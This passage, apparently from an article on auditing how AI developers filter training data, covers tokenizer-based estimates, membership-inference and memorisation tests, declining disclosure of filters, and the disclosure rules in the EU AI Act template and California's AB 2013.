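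A tokenizer's training data may also differ from the model's. Meta reported that books made up 4.5% of LLaMA's training data, but the method estimated that they made up 23.1% of its tokenizer's. Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer on a separate collection. Developers also reuse tokenizers. OLMo and DCLM use one that another team trained on the Pile, so it contains no information about how OLMo and DCLM's developers filtered their data. A tokenizer also can't reflect a filter that the developer applied after training it.

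The remaining option is to test the model. Membership inference methods estimate whether a particular document was in the training data, usually from the probability the model gives to its text. Hayase and colleagues call this extremely difficult, and cite a survey in which many methods did little better than guessing when the developers had deduplicated the training data.

Vinagre and colleagues gave several models the first half of documents from the Portuguese corpus and counted how many words of the second half each model reproduced before it made a mistake. AMALIA, which was trained on an earlier version of this corpus, reproduced 0.696 words on average, and EuroLLM, the model its developers had started from, reproduced 0.704. The team was checking for memorisation, so the low scores were good news for privacy. But an auditor couldn't have used this test to tell which model had trained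 on the corpus.

Averaging over many documents worked better. AMALIA predicted the text of 10,000 random pages from the filtered output much better than the other models did. An auditor could test a single category in the same way, by comparing how well two matched versions of a model predict its text. With only one model, a poor score could mean either that the category was missing from the training data or that its text is hard to predict. Comparing matched versions would distinguish between these explanations, but usually only the developer can afford to train them.

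### What developers disclose, and what the law requires

These indirect methods matter because developers now publish less about their filters than they used to. Stranisci and Hardmeier trace this change in their survey of technical reports. The developers of early models such as BERT did not consider harmful content in the training data. After an influential critique of large language models in 2021, several teams published both their filters and the results. Most developers of recent models release neither, though exceptions include the teams behind Dolma and RedPajama.

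Datasheets and model cards, the standard templates for describing a dataset or a model, haven't reversed this trend. They led to detailed reports at first, but recent reports follow the same templates and are vaguer. Dolma's developers were unusual in testing their toxicity classifier on different dialects of English. Because the survey searched the reports for keywords such as "filter", "toxic" and "quality", it may have missed filters described in other words.

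The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a "common minimal baseline" for this summary. In the general information section, the Commission asks providers to describe the training data after pre-processing and before training. This is the kept set, so the description does not reveal what the pool contained.

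Another section of the template deals with data processing. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this section covers matters that affect people's legal rights, such as copyright, and includes details about the removal of illegal content. Companies can choose to add more. By this description, a company would have to report how it removed illegal material, but not how many pages its quality classifier rejected or which dialects they were in. Most of the other documentation the Act requires is confidential, so regulators may learn more than the public does.

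California's training data law, AB 2013, applies to generative AI systems offered to the state's residents. It required developers to post documentation on their websites by January 1, 2026, including a high-level summary of the datasets they used (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 3111*). The summary must cover "whether there was any cleaning, processing, or other modification to the datasets" and the intended purpose of those changes (item 9 in FindLaw's text). Under a literal reading, a developer could meet this requirement by stating that it had filtered the data to improve quality.

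The enacted wording of this item requires developers to disclose that they filtered the data and why, but not how they did it or what they removed. In the earlier version of the bill that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, the same item called for "a description of any cleaning, processing, or other modification". That description might have included the rules and thresholds an auditor needs to rerun a filter.
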